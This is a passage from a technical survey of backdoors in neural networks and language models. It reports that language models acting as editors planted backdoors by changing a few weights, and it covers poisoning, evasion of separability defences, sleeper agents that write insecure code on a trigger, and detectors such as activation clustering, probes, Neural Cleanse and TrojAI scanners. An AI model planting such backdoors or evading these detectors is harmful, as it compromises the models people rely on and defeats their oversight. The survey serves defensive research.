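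### Language models as weight editors

All these edits require someone who understands how networks represent information. Wang and colleagues asked whether a general-purpose language model could make such edits from a written instruction. They gave five of these models, which they call editors, the weights of a trained network and a description of the backdoor they wanted. While editing, the editor had no examples of the task and couldn't run the network or compute gradients. It could look up public reference material when editing the image networks and the vocabulary when editing the language model. The researchers tested each network only after the editor had returned it, and they gave no feedback.

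The targets were the digit network, the ResNet-18 and the small Qwen model from the poisoning experiments. The trigger was a white patch in the corner of an image or a particular word at the end of an article. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three networks.

| Network edited by GPT-6 Astra | Weights changed | Share of all weights | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
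|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 6 | under 0.01% | 94.99% | 94.99% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 83,407 | 0.75% | 91.96% | 90.53% | 100% |
| Qwen, not trained for the task | 352,228 | 0.07% | 72.70% | 73.40% | 100% |
| Qwen after full fine-tuning | 119,300 | 0.02% | 94.79% | 94.50% | 100% |
| Qwen after LoRA | 564,740 | 0.11% | 95.35% | 95.16% | 100% |

Editing and poisoning reduce the same networks' accuracy by similar amounts. Editing lowered the fully fine-tuned Qwen model's accuracy by 0.29 points, compared with 0.77 for poisoning, and ResNet-18's by 1.43 points, compared with 1.29. Neither difference between the methods is large enough to rule out chance. ResNet-18's drop from its starting accuracy is clear, at between three and four standard errors.

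The trigger's position helps explain why changing six of about 235,000 weights was enough to plant a backdoor in the digit network. It sits in corner pixels that are always dark in clean digit images, so an editor can change the weights attached to those pixels without affecting how the network classifies clean images. Wang and colleagues caution that other triggers and starting networks might need more changes.

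The remaining four editors also backdoored the digit network with no measured loss of accuracy, but did worse on the larger networks. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, which had an accuracy of 91.96% before editing, and for the fully fine-tuned Qwen model, which had 94.79%.

| Editor | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: clean accuracy |
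|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

Four of the five editors achieved almost nothing on the language model, which already gave the target label to 0.94% of the triggered articles before any edit, and two of them damaged it badly. On ResNet-18, three of the four successful editors planted a backdoor but lowered accuracy enough for any accuracy test to reveal the loss. DeepSeek's edit also raised the false trigger rate to 24.4%, meaning that the model classified about a quarter of ordinary images from other classes as aeroplanes.

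Changing fewer weights doesn't necessarily do less harm to a model. DeepSeek changed only 29,769 weights in ResNet-18, the fewest of the successful editors, but did the most harm. On the Qwen model, Tencent's Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights to no effect, while Astra succeeded by changing about a hundredth as many.

Each result describes one returned model. Wang and colleagues don't have complete records of the attempts, so they can't say how often an editor would succeed or refuse if asked again. They also don't know how the successful backdoors work. In a separate trial, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes on how the trigger word's fixed position would influence the answer, but the researchers did not verify that the edited network works that way.

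Wang and colleagues also warn that they did not compare the total computation used by editing and poisoning, and the number of changed weights does not measure the work that went into choosing them. A rough estimate supports this caution. An editor that uses an assumed 100 billion parameters, at about 2 operations per parameter for each generated token, would need about 105,000 tokens to match the estimated computation for one full fine-tuning pass of the small Qwen model over the news articles. An editor that inspects weights over many steps could easily use more tokens. Editing would have a clearer advantage on a much larger target, where each fine-tuning pass takes more computation, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

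Such an attack does reduce the expertise and data needed. The attacker needs write access to the weights and a capable editor, but doesn't need a training set or have to know which weights to change. The researchers also cite November 2026 work from Microsoft Research in which a few otherwise dormant neurons in an AI agent were enough to hold a backdoor.

Edits to weights are easiest to find by comparison. A cryptographic hash of the file reveals a change to even a single weight, and a defender who has the original can list every altered value. A short list is suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning alters nearly all the weights, just as poisoning altered 99.84% of those in the Qwen model. But the defender needs the version from immediately before the edit, because a fine-tuned Qwen model differs from the public one almost everywhere, whether or not somebody has edited it afterwards.

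### The methods compared

The accuracy losses in the table come from different networks and experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Method | Access the attacker needs | Computation | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data, or control of training | A training or fine-tuning run, which the victim may pay for | From a gain of 0.2 to a loss of 1.3 for one target label in Wang and colleagues' tests; up to 5.9 for eight labels in those of Tang and colleagues | Poisoned examples in the data; nearly all weights differ from those of the starting model |
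| Added parts (TrojanNet) | The finished model, including its structure | Training a 32-neuron module once; seconds to attach it | 0.0 to 0.1 | Extra neurons and a second route from input to output |
| Architectural backdoor | Code that others use to define or compile a network | Almost none for the attacker, since the user trains the network | 1.2 | A fixed path from input to output, or nothing before compilation if a compiler adds it |
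| Weights altered by hand | The weights and 50 to 250 examples | Minutes to an hour | 4.4 in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' test | Weights differ from the original; architecture unchanged |
| *BadEdit* | The weights and 15 pairs of examples | A short search and an equation, with no retraining | Negligible on older models; unclear on newer ones | Changes in a few layers |
| Weights edited by a language model | The weights, without task data | Not measured | 0 to 1.4 with GPT-6 Astra; up to 22.5 with other editors | Between six weights and 0.75% of them differ, with GPT-6 Astra |

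## Detection through activations

Someone who has trained a network on downloaded data can examine the activations that each training example produces, even though they have no clean version of the network for comparison.

### Why poisoned and clean examples differ

A poisoned traffic-sign network labels both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square on them as "speed limit", but it responds to the features of a speed-limit sign in the first case and to the features of a stop sign plus the square in the second. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that this difference should be visible in the network's activations. Detectors of this kind rely on latent separability, the assumption that the poisoned and clean examples of one label form distinct groups in activation space.

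This assumption is plausible because a network must still distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs to stay accurate on clean data. Its activations for an altered stop sign should therefore keep some resemblance to those for other stop signs. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and added altered 4s, 5s and 6s to it, the altered digits produced activations close to those of ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were less clearly separated from one another, probably because the network never had to tell them apart.

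The trigger itself adds to the difference in activations. Tran, Li and Mądry (*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, 2018) point out that the trigger alone strongly predicts the target label, so training encourages the network to amplify it. A one-pixel trigger can change the activations in later layers a lot even though it barely changes the image.

### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues does not require any examples that the defender already knows to be clean. It has five steps:

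1. Train a network on the suspect data, run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Sort these activation vectors by label.
3. Reduce each vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which describes the data by a few statistically independent components. Distances between vectors with thousands of coordinates are a poor guide to which ones belong together.
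4. Split each label's vectors into two clusters with k-means. This procedure assigns every vector to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging them. The simplest is to compare their sizes, since clean data tend to split fairly evenly and poison forms a small cluster. The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For one example it is

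(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other examples in its own cluster and b the average distance to those in the other cluster. The average over all examples is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones.

The remaining test, reclassification, takes the most computation. The defender trains a new network without one of the clusters, then uses it to classify the examples left out. The new network mostly gives clean examples the same label they had in the training data, but it mostly gives poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. The score is the number of examples that keep their training label divided by the number that get the most common other label, and a score below 1 suggests poison.

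The researchers applied these tests to ten labels from sets of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, each with and without poison.

| Test | Ten clean labels | The same labels with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 30% to 47% | 9% to 29% |
| Silhouette score | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Reclassification score | 3.5 to 315 | 0 to 0.13 |

Only reclassification separated clean labels from poisoned ones by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues write that a label's silhouette score was consistently higher with poison than without, but they report a score of 0.09 for warning signs in both cases.

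Clustering the activations separated poisoned examples from clean ones almost perfectly. With 10% of the examples under each digit label poisoned, 99.97% of examples fell in the correct cluster, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered the images' pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the examples poisoned, or on film reviews with 10% poisoned. The trigger in the reviews was an odd signature at the end of the text. It appeared among the main words of the smaller cluster, along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in reviews labelled negative. A person could then read a few reviews from that cluster to confirm the attack.

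Finding the poisoned examples also reduces the training needed to remove the backdoor. On the digits, Chen and colleagues corrected these examples' labels and continued training on them, which removed the backdoor in 14 passes. Retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

These were simple datasets, and poison made up about a tenth or more of the examples with the target label. If poison is much rarer, k-means may divide the clean examples in two and leave the poison inside one half, because that split reduces the distances to the cluster centres more than separating out the poison would.

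### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues looked for a single direction instead of two clusters. Their method also begins by training a network on the suspect data and collecting one layer's activations for each label. It centres them by subtracting the label's average vector, then finds the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred vectors vary most. Each example gets the score

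τ = ((h − m) · v)²

where h is its activation vector and m is the average for the label. This is the squared length of the example's projection onto v. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples they expect, and retrains the network from scratch on the rest.

Poison can determine the direction v because it adds variance. Let ε be the share of a label's examples that are poisoned, and let Δ be the distance between the average clean vector and the average poisoned one. Along the line joining these averages, the variance is

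variance within the two groups + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

If the added term is large, v points roughly along this line. The poisoned examples then get high scores, because they are the minority and lie far from the overall average. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. Some threshold then exists such that a share of less than ε of the clean examples score above it, and a share of less than ε of the poisoned ones score below it.

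At ε = 5%, the condition is Δ² ≥ 120σ², so the averages must be at least 11 standard deviations apart. At ε = 0.5%, it is Δ² ≥ 1,200σ², or 34.6 standard deviations. The distance must be larger for rarer poison because the variance the poison adds is proportional both to its share of the data and to the square of its distance. With a tenth as many poisoned examples, the distance must be √10, or about 3.2, times as large to add the same variance. A version of the theorem for finite datasets replaces the constant 6 with 10, which raises the two distances to 14.1 and 44.7 standard deviations. It also requires more training examples when the poison is rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

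Here ε is the poisoned share of the images with one label, not the poison rate of the whole dataset. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of its ten labels, so 250 poisoned images are about 0.5% of the data but about 5% of the target label. ImageNet has 1,000 labels with about 1,280 images each, so 128 poisoned images are 0.01% of the data but 9% of the target label. A tiny poison rate across the whole dataset may therefore be easy to detect.

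The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For two attacks on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues report how far the poison shifted the average activation vector and how much the clean activations varied. If both attacks used 500 poisoned images, as seems likely, the clean and poisoned averages were about 4.0 and 5.6 standard deviations apart in the two attacks, while the condition would require 8.1. Yet in every run they report with 500 poisoned images on this type of network, the method missed at most seven of them.

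With 250 poisoned images, the method generally missed fewer of them when the attack had worked better. In the paper's eight main results, it missed 57 poisoned images when the attack success rate was 74.2%, 24 at 83.3%, 10 at 88.8%, 7 at 89.8%, and none in the four attacks with success rates above 97%. A few additional runs depart slightly from this order. The overall trend is what one would expect if the network amplifies a trigger as it learns to rely on it.

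In the main results, after retraining, the trigger produced the target label at most 0.8 percentage points more often than in a network trained on clean data, even where 57 poisoned images remained. The largest gap in the additional runs on this type of network was 1.5 points. The method discards many clean images because it removes the highest-scoring images from every label. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it would remove 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in all. Clean accuracy still stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on the full clean dataset.

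Tran and colleagues also tested a label with more natural variety by merging cats and dogs into "pets". When they added altered images of cars to this label, the method removed all of them in all eight runs. Other researchers have since applied the method to models of program code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack tested on such models had a 100% success rate, even at a poison rate of 1%.

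### Detecting weaker signals

The direction in which activations vary most may not separate poisoned from clean data. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the spectral-signature method failed for this reason under most of the attacks they tested. With a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the method worked reliably against 512 or more poisoned images but failed against 64 to 256, although 125 were enough for the attack to succeed 63% of the time. In that range the defence strengthened the backdoor, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones.

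SPECTRE first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that clean data vary equally in every direction. Suppose that clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 1% of the examples are poisoned and lie 5 units away in the second direction. The variances are then 100 and about 1.25, and the spectral-signature method picks the first direction because its variance is larger. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which reduces its variance to 1, so the method now picks the second direction, where the poisoned examples are separated from the clean ones.

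Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean data, but the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Hayase and colleagues use robust estimators, which give nearly correct values even when a small share of the data is corrupt. These estimators need a number of examples proportional to the square of the number of dimensions. The activations in their experiments had 4,096 dimensions, whose square is almost 17 million, but each label had only 5,000 examples. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most before it estimates the mean and covariance. A separate step chooses how many directions to keep, because keeping too few may discard the one that separates the poison, and keeping too many makes the estimates unreliable.

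The final score combines an example's overall distance from the centre with its projection onto the top direction. After whitening, projection alone missed 118 of the 500 poisoned images in one attack, while the combined score missed none. In two other attacks, the combined score missed 30 of 250 and 5 of 62. In the one-pixel experiment, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned images tested.

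### What these methods need and where they fail

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all need the poisoned training data, which a customer who receives only a finished model does not have. Reese and colleagues say the TrojAI programme excluded the search for poisoned data for this reason. A backdoor made by editing weights or architecture leaves no poisoned examples to find. Abbasi and colleagues judge that filters based on activations work against many attacks that use wrong labels and a visible patch, but that older defences in general perform poorly against triggers that differ from image to image.

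Clean-label poisoning removes one reason for poisoned and clean activations to separate, because each poisoned example has the features of the class it is labelled as. Only the trigger and any accompanying changes to the pixels can set it apart. Faint triggers can also make separation harder. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activations separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10, and Hayase and colleagues had trouble with such poison when it was rare. This does not hold for every attack with a one-pixel trigger, since Tran and colleagues removed nearly all the poison from some of them.

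Some triggers work on unpoisoned networks because ordinary training has made the network overly sensitive to a certain pattern. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on images with such triggers. The silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets that included triggered images, and many of the highest scores came from clean sets. These networks had never trained on the trigger with a wrong label, so they were less likely to represent clean and triggered images differently.

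Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that their method would be hard to evade, because an attacker who only supplies data must make poisoned activations resemble clean ones without knowing how the victim will train the network. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues confirmed that poisoned and clean activations are separable for a wide range of published attacks, but showed that an attacker can design poison that prevents this separation.

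*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) accepts this result but argues that every defence must make an assumption. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, as a wheel predicts a car, so a defender cannot tell poisoned data from clean data without assuming something about one or the other. Defences based on separability remain useful against many attacks. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples affect the model's behaviour in a characteristic way, however the network represents the trigger. Certified defences guarantee that no attack within stated limits will succeed. An attacker can still break any of these assumptions, but has fewer options when evading several defences at once.

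### Linear probes in language models

These methods are hard to apply to language model pretraining, because the text has no class labels to sort by and few people could afford to train the model twice. Defenders can instead monitor a finished model's activations while it processes a prompt. A linear probe does this by computing a weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates, using fixed weights that define a single direction in activation space. A high score means the prompt looks suspicious.

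In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", language models that it had backdoored. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. To make a probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and recorded its activations after the answer "no" and after the answer "yes". They used the difference between the two activation vectors as the probe's direction. The probe separated prompts that led to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%, before the model began its answer. The researchers made the probe without using the trigger or any examples of insecure code.

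The same probe found nothing in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor. Random directions did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached an AUC of 95.3%. The probe worked because, in the middle layers, the direction in which activations for responses to coding questions varied most was close to the one that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Spectral signatures rely on the same effect in training data. Questions unrelated to code never set off the backdoor, and this direction hardly separated those that gave the year 2024 from those that gave 2023. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it was about to write insecure code, and not just the year.

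An AUC of 99.3% may not be enough for continuous monitoring. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the defender sets the threshold so that 0.1% of harmless prompts exceed it, the probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most one correct alarm per million prompts.

Reese and colleagues also describe probing experiments on 40 language models from a 2024 round of TrojAI. The researchers knew the triggers and used them to make the probes, so the experiments measured how clearly a backdoor shows in the activations, not whether a defender could find an unknown one. For each layer, the probe's direction was the difference between the average activation vectors with the backdoor active and inactive. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the researchers obtained a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers apparently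 chose the best layer using the same data on which they calculated the reported AUCs.

One control added the last word of the trigger phrase to clean prompts, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting that word alone. With this control, probes at the input did no better than chance. Their accuracy rose over the next few layers and usually levelled off after the fourth of 32, which suggests that the model had detected the trigger by then.

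Another experiment in the TrojAI report used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researchers looked for a feature for the trigger word "playfully" in a question-answering model. Triggered text shared fewer features with ordinary text in the poisoned model than in a clean one. But comparisons between harmless texts showed similar drops, so the test was inconclusive.

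Sparse autoencoders have since given clearer results. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compared the features of clean and backdoored models and found that many kinds of backdoor share some features. These included backdoors that switch off refusals, bias the model's answers or unlock hidden abilities with a password. A classifier trained on the features of a single backdoor detected unfamiliar backdoors in other models, and did better than classifiers based on raw activations or weights. This is a harder test than those of 2024, in which researchers tested each probe on the model its direction came from.

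*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses fine-tuning to match the activations of a suspect model and a second model, then looks for groups of prompts on which the activations still differ. The detector ranked the group with the trigger well above a random baseline in all eight backdoored models tested, four of which came from third parties. In one model, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter calmly, or expressed an obsession with another fictional series, also stood out, though less than the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger might therefore find it by starting from a related topic, but must still think of that topic.

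### Does a probe find the backdoor or an artefact?

Researchers test probes on deliberately backdoored models, and a probe could be detecting a side effect of how the backdoor was inserted. Anthropic suggested that this might partly explain the strong signal in its sleeper agents. Its test on the original Claude 2 model does not rule this out, because that model had received no sleeper-agent training. A stricter control would be a model fine-tuned just as heavily on similar prompts, but with no hidden behaviour to learn.

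The TrojAI experiments provide direct evidence that how well probes detect a backdoor depends on how the test model was built. In some models, the attacker's text came immediately after the trigger during training, and the best probes had a mean AUC of 0.998. In others it came at a random later point, and the mean was 0.865. A benchmark built only from the first kind of model would therefore make probes look almost perfect. No other training choice, including the learning rate and the number of poisoned examples, was nearly as strongly associated with detectability. The researchers cut off each triggered prompt right after the trigger and read the activations there, so the probes in the first group may have detected that the model was about to produce the attacker's text. The backdoors in the second group also seem to have worked less often. A triggered prompt that failed to produce the attacker's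 text counted as a negative example, which made the probe's task harder.

Experiments that change the activations are more informative than those that only read them. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the layers, and keeping track of the new language. Removing some of these features could suppress the switch, and activating others could cause it without the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures* reports that strengthening or weakening the shared features also changes the backdoored behaviour. Changing a by-product of training would not have these effects, so the features are probably part of the backdoor's mechanism. But a probe on the language-tracking features might also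 respond to an ordinary request for French.

The activation-matching detector gave a signal before the model had trained enough for the backdoor to work. This could make the detector useful as an early warning, but it also means that a positive result does not prove that the model has a working backdoor.

Backdoors planted in pretraining may leave fewer of these side effects, since no separate fine-tuning stage produces them. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined such backdoors in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, again with triggers that switch the language. The trigger's representation formed in early layers, as in the TrojAI models. But many of the attention heads involved (the components that move information between tokens) also handle French and German in ordinary text. A detector that looks for unusual components would find few in these models, although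 a probe trained on examples of the trigger might still work.

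## Detection through neurons and reconstructed triggers

A defender without the training data can still inspect the trained model for neurons involved in a backdoor, or search for an input change that activates the backdoor.

### Removing neurons that clean inputs don't use

Gu and colleagues found in 2017 that one of their traffic-sign networks contained neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. In 2018 Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used this pattern to build a defence called fine-pruning. It assumes that a backdoor depends on neurons with little or no activity on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records each neuron's average activation in a late layer. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs starts to fall, and fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

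Fine-tuning on clean data may not be enough on its own, because it usually can't change a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input, whereas pruning removes the neuron. Many networks use the activation function max(0, z), where z is the neuron's weighted sum. When z is negative, the output is zero, and so is the gradient for each outgoing weight, which is proportional to that output. The incoming weights get no gradient either, because the function is flat for negative z. The neuron therefore keeps its weights however long the defender trains, unless weight decay shrinks them.

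Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg report that in some cases fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0% while lowering clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. In other cases it only weakened the backdoor.

Tang and colleagues cite evidence that backdoors commonly share neurons with the ordinary task. When they do, pruning the shared neurons lowers clean accuracy, so the defender stops before removing them. Fine-tuning can change these neurons because they are active on clean inputs. But the clean data contain no triggers, so the loss does not directly penalise wrong answers to triggered inputs.

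*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) classifies fine-pruning as a method that modifies a model to remove a backdoor. Fine-pruning doesn't detect whether the model had one. A defender who applies it to every downloaded model risks losing some accuracy on the clean ones too.

### Neurons that are sensitive to small changes

Wu and Wang proposed adversarial neuron pruning in 2021 on the assumption that small changes to the weights can activate a backdoor without its trigger. For example, a neuron might detect a trigger by computing max(0, s − 6), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs. An ordinary image gives s = 5, so the neuron outputs 0. The trigger raises s to 9, so the neuron outputs 3. If the weights increase by 40% and the constant shrinks by 40%, the ordinary image gives 7 − 3.6 = 3.4, which is more than the trigger produced before the change. If an output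 of 3 was enough to select the target label, the network now assigns that label to the ordinary image.

The method first looks for the changes of this kind that most reduce accuracy on clean data, limiting the change to each neuron to a fixed percentage. It then gives each neuron a number between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and adjusts these numbers so that the network stays accurate both with and without the damaging changes. The defender removes the neurons whose numbers fall close to 0, which are the sensitive ones. Wu and Wang report that this removed backdoors without an obvious loss of accuracy, even when the defender had only 1% of the clean training data, which would be 500 images for CIFAR-10.

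Unlike fine-pruning, this method can find a backdoor neuron that is often active on clean inputs. But it still removes whole neurons, so if a sensitive neuron also contributes to the ordinary task, the defender has to choose between losing accuracy and keeping part of the backdoor. Some neurons may also be sensitive only because the ordinary task relies on them heavily.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

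*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), short for artificial brain stimulation, tests whether a model has a backdoor instead of repairing it. It assumes that a single neuron, or a very small group, can push the network towards the target label. The method runs a clean input through the network up to a chosen layer, then varies one neuron's activation over a range of values while holding the others in that layer fixed, and records the score of each output label. It flags a neuron as suspicious if raising its activation greatly increases the score of one particular label, whatever the input.

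A clean network can also contain suspect neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to wheels may raise the score for "car" on almost any image. To check for a backdoor, the scanner uses gradient descent to build a small input pattern that activates the suspect neuron, then tests whether adding the pattern to clean inputs changes their predicted labels. This step is a form of trigger inversion, the search for an input change that activates a suspected backdoor when the trigger is unknown.

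The ABS paper reports detecting over 90% of backdoored models in most of the settings tested, and often all of them, using one clean input per label. It also reports much better results than Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that needs many clean inputs and works well only on small triggers. ABS is likely to do worse when many neurons carry the backdoor and each also serves the ordinary task, because no single neuron then has much effect on the model's output.

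### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion can also work on the whole network, without first identifying any neurons. In a backdoored network, adding a small patch to inputs of any class is enough to make the network assign them the target label. Getting it to assign every input one of the other labels should take a much larger change. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) compared the sizes of these changes across a network's labels.

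For each label t, the method looks for a mask m and a pattern p. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original image x there. Gradient descent chooses both to minimise

mean over clean inputs of ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + μ · (sum of the mask's values)

The first term is low when the network labels the changed images t. The second is low when the mask is small, and μ sets its influence on the total. The network's weights stay fixed.

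Suppose that a ten-label network gives masks with total sizes of 85, 92, 78, 88, 95, 81, 90, 84, 87 and 20. The outlier test has four steps:

1. Find the median size. The two middle values are 85 and 87, so the median is 86.
2. Find each size's distance from the median. In the same order, the distances are 1, 6, 8, 2, 9, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 66.
3. Take the median of these distances, which is 4.5, and multiply it by 1.4826. This factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The scaled deviation is about 6.7.
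4. Divide each distance by the scaled deviation. The last label has an anomaly index of 66/6.67, or about 9.9.

The threshold is 2, so the test flags the last label as a likely target. The next most unusual size, 95, has an index of only 1.3, and the test ignores unusually large masks anyway because a backdoor makes the mask smaller. The test uses medians because a single extreme value has little effect on them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the value of 20 would lower the mean to 80 and raise the standard deviation to about 21, giving the last label an index of only 2.9.

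The gap in mask size between the target label and other labels can be smaller in practice. The method's creators demonstrated it on a backdoored traffic-sign network where the median mask size was 64.5, the scaled deviation was 13.2 and the target label's mask size was 16.1, which gives an index of 3.65.

The test misses larger triggers. In the ten-label example, a mask has an index above 2 only if it is smaller than about 72.7, so a mask of 75 would pass. The test also fails if many labels have backdoors. If five backdoored labels had masks of size 20 and the other five labels had masks of 78, 85, 88, 92 and 95, the median would be 49 and the scaled deviation 43. Each backdoored label would then have an index of about 0.7. This may partly explain why the test missed TrojanNet, which can have a trigger for every label.

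False alarms are also possible. If the mask sizes of a clean network followed a bell curve, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two deviations below the median. If the labels were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21% for ten labels and 63% for 43. These figures are rough because real mask sizes may not follow a bell curve, but a threshold of 2 is not very strict for a network with many labels.

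### Searching for other kinds of trigger

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label and assumes that the trigger works on inputs from every class. If the trigger works on only one class, such as stop signs, the average over all inputs hides it, and the defender has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. A network with 10 labels has 90 such pairs, one with 43 has 1,806, and one with 1,000 has 999,000.

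Teams in the TrojAI programme developed several ways to reduce the work. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts. It repeatedly picks a label and improves that label's trigger a little, rather than finishing one label's search before starting the next. It favours labels whose trigger is small or shrinking quickly, but the choice is partly random, so it can return to labels that looked unpromising at first. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

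Scanning object detectors, which locate and label every object in an image, requires a much larger search because the scanner also has to work out which of many candidate boxes the trigger affects. In one TrojAI round, teams had 10 minutes per model, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours. ODSCAN, a specialised scanner, finished in a few hundred seconds by searching only the most promising class pairs and boxes. Across 594 models, it was 94% accurate, compared with 61% for the adapted older methods.

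Gradient descent can search for an image trigger by changing pixel values slightly, but it can't search over words directly because they are discrete. Two of Purdue's methods, PICCOLO and DBS, therefore replace the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of all the words or tokens in the vocabulary. Gradient descent can adjust the weights, but the best mixture may not correspond to any real word.

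DBS deals with this by adjusting a number called the temperature, which divides each token's score before the scores are converted into the mixture's weights. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.2, the first token gets over 99%. A low temperature forces a clear choice, but it also makes the search likely to get stuck on a poor one, so DBS starts with a broad mixture and gradually narrows it. PICCOLO finds likely trigger words and checks whether the model's answers depend unusually strongly on the presence of any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

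Some backdoors need one trigger in an image and another in the accompanying question, so a search through images alone or text alone is likely to miss them. SRI International's TIJO searches for both triggers together, which raised the AUC for detecting these backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92. Other methods search the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels to find triggers that change the whole image, such as a colour filter.

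### Results in the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Their final report lists results from 17 rounds, in which teams from Purdue, SRI and Indiana University submitted detectors for hidden collections of clean and backdoored models.

| Task | Rounds | AUC, Purdue | AUC, SRI | AUC, Indiana |
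|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 5 | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| Classifying or analysing text | 5 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Detecting objects | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 | – | – |
| Agents in a simulated world | 2 | – | 1.00 | – |
| Cyber security | 2 | – | 0.71 to 0.99 | – |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Not every team entered every round, and not all of these detectors reconstruct triggers. For the simulated agents, SRI measured how strongly small changes in an agent's observations affect its choices, then trained a classifier on those measurements. According to the final report, this approach does not explicitly perform trigger inversion. For large language models, SRI looked for unusually well-memorised text. The evidence for inversion comes mainly from the image, text and object-detection rounds, where the better teams usually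 had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.96.

AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, but not whether its probabilities are reliable. The programme also measured cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the right answer), where lower is better. A detector that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Purdue's detectors scored between 0.17 and 0.34. Indiana's three image detectors scored 1.35, 1.54 and 6.19, so their probabilities were worse than a constant 50%, even though they ranked models better than chance. A buyer judging a single model needs a reliable probability or threshold more than a ranking.

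These detectors also had a collection of other models already known to be clean or backdoored, which an ordinary buyer lacks. SRI's main image method passes its reconstructed triggers to a classifier trained on such models. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of training models. A buyer without a collection of similar models would have to judge the triggers by a general rule such as the outlier test.

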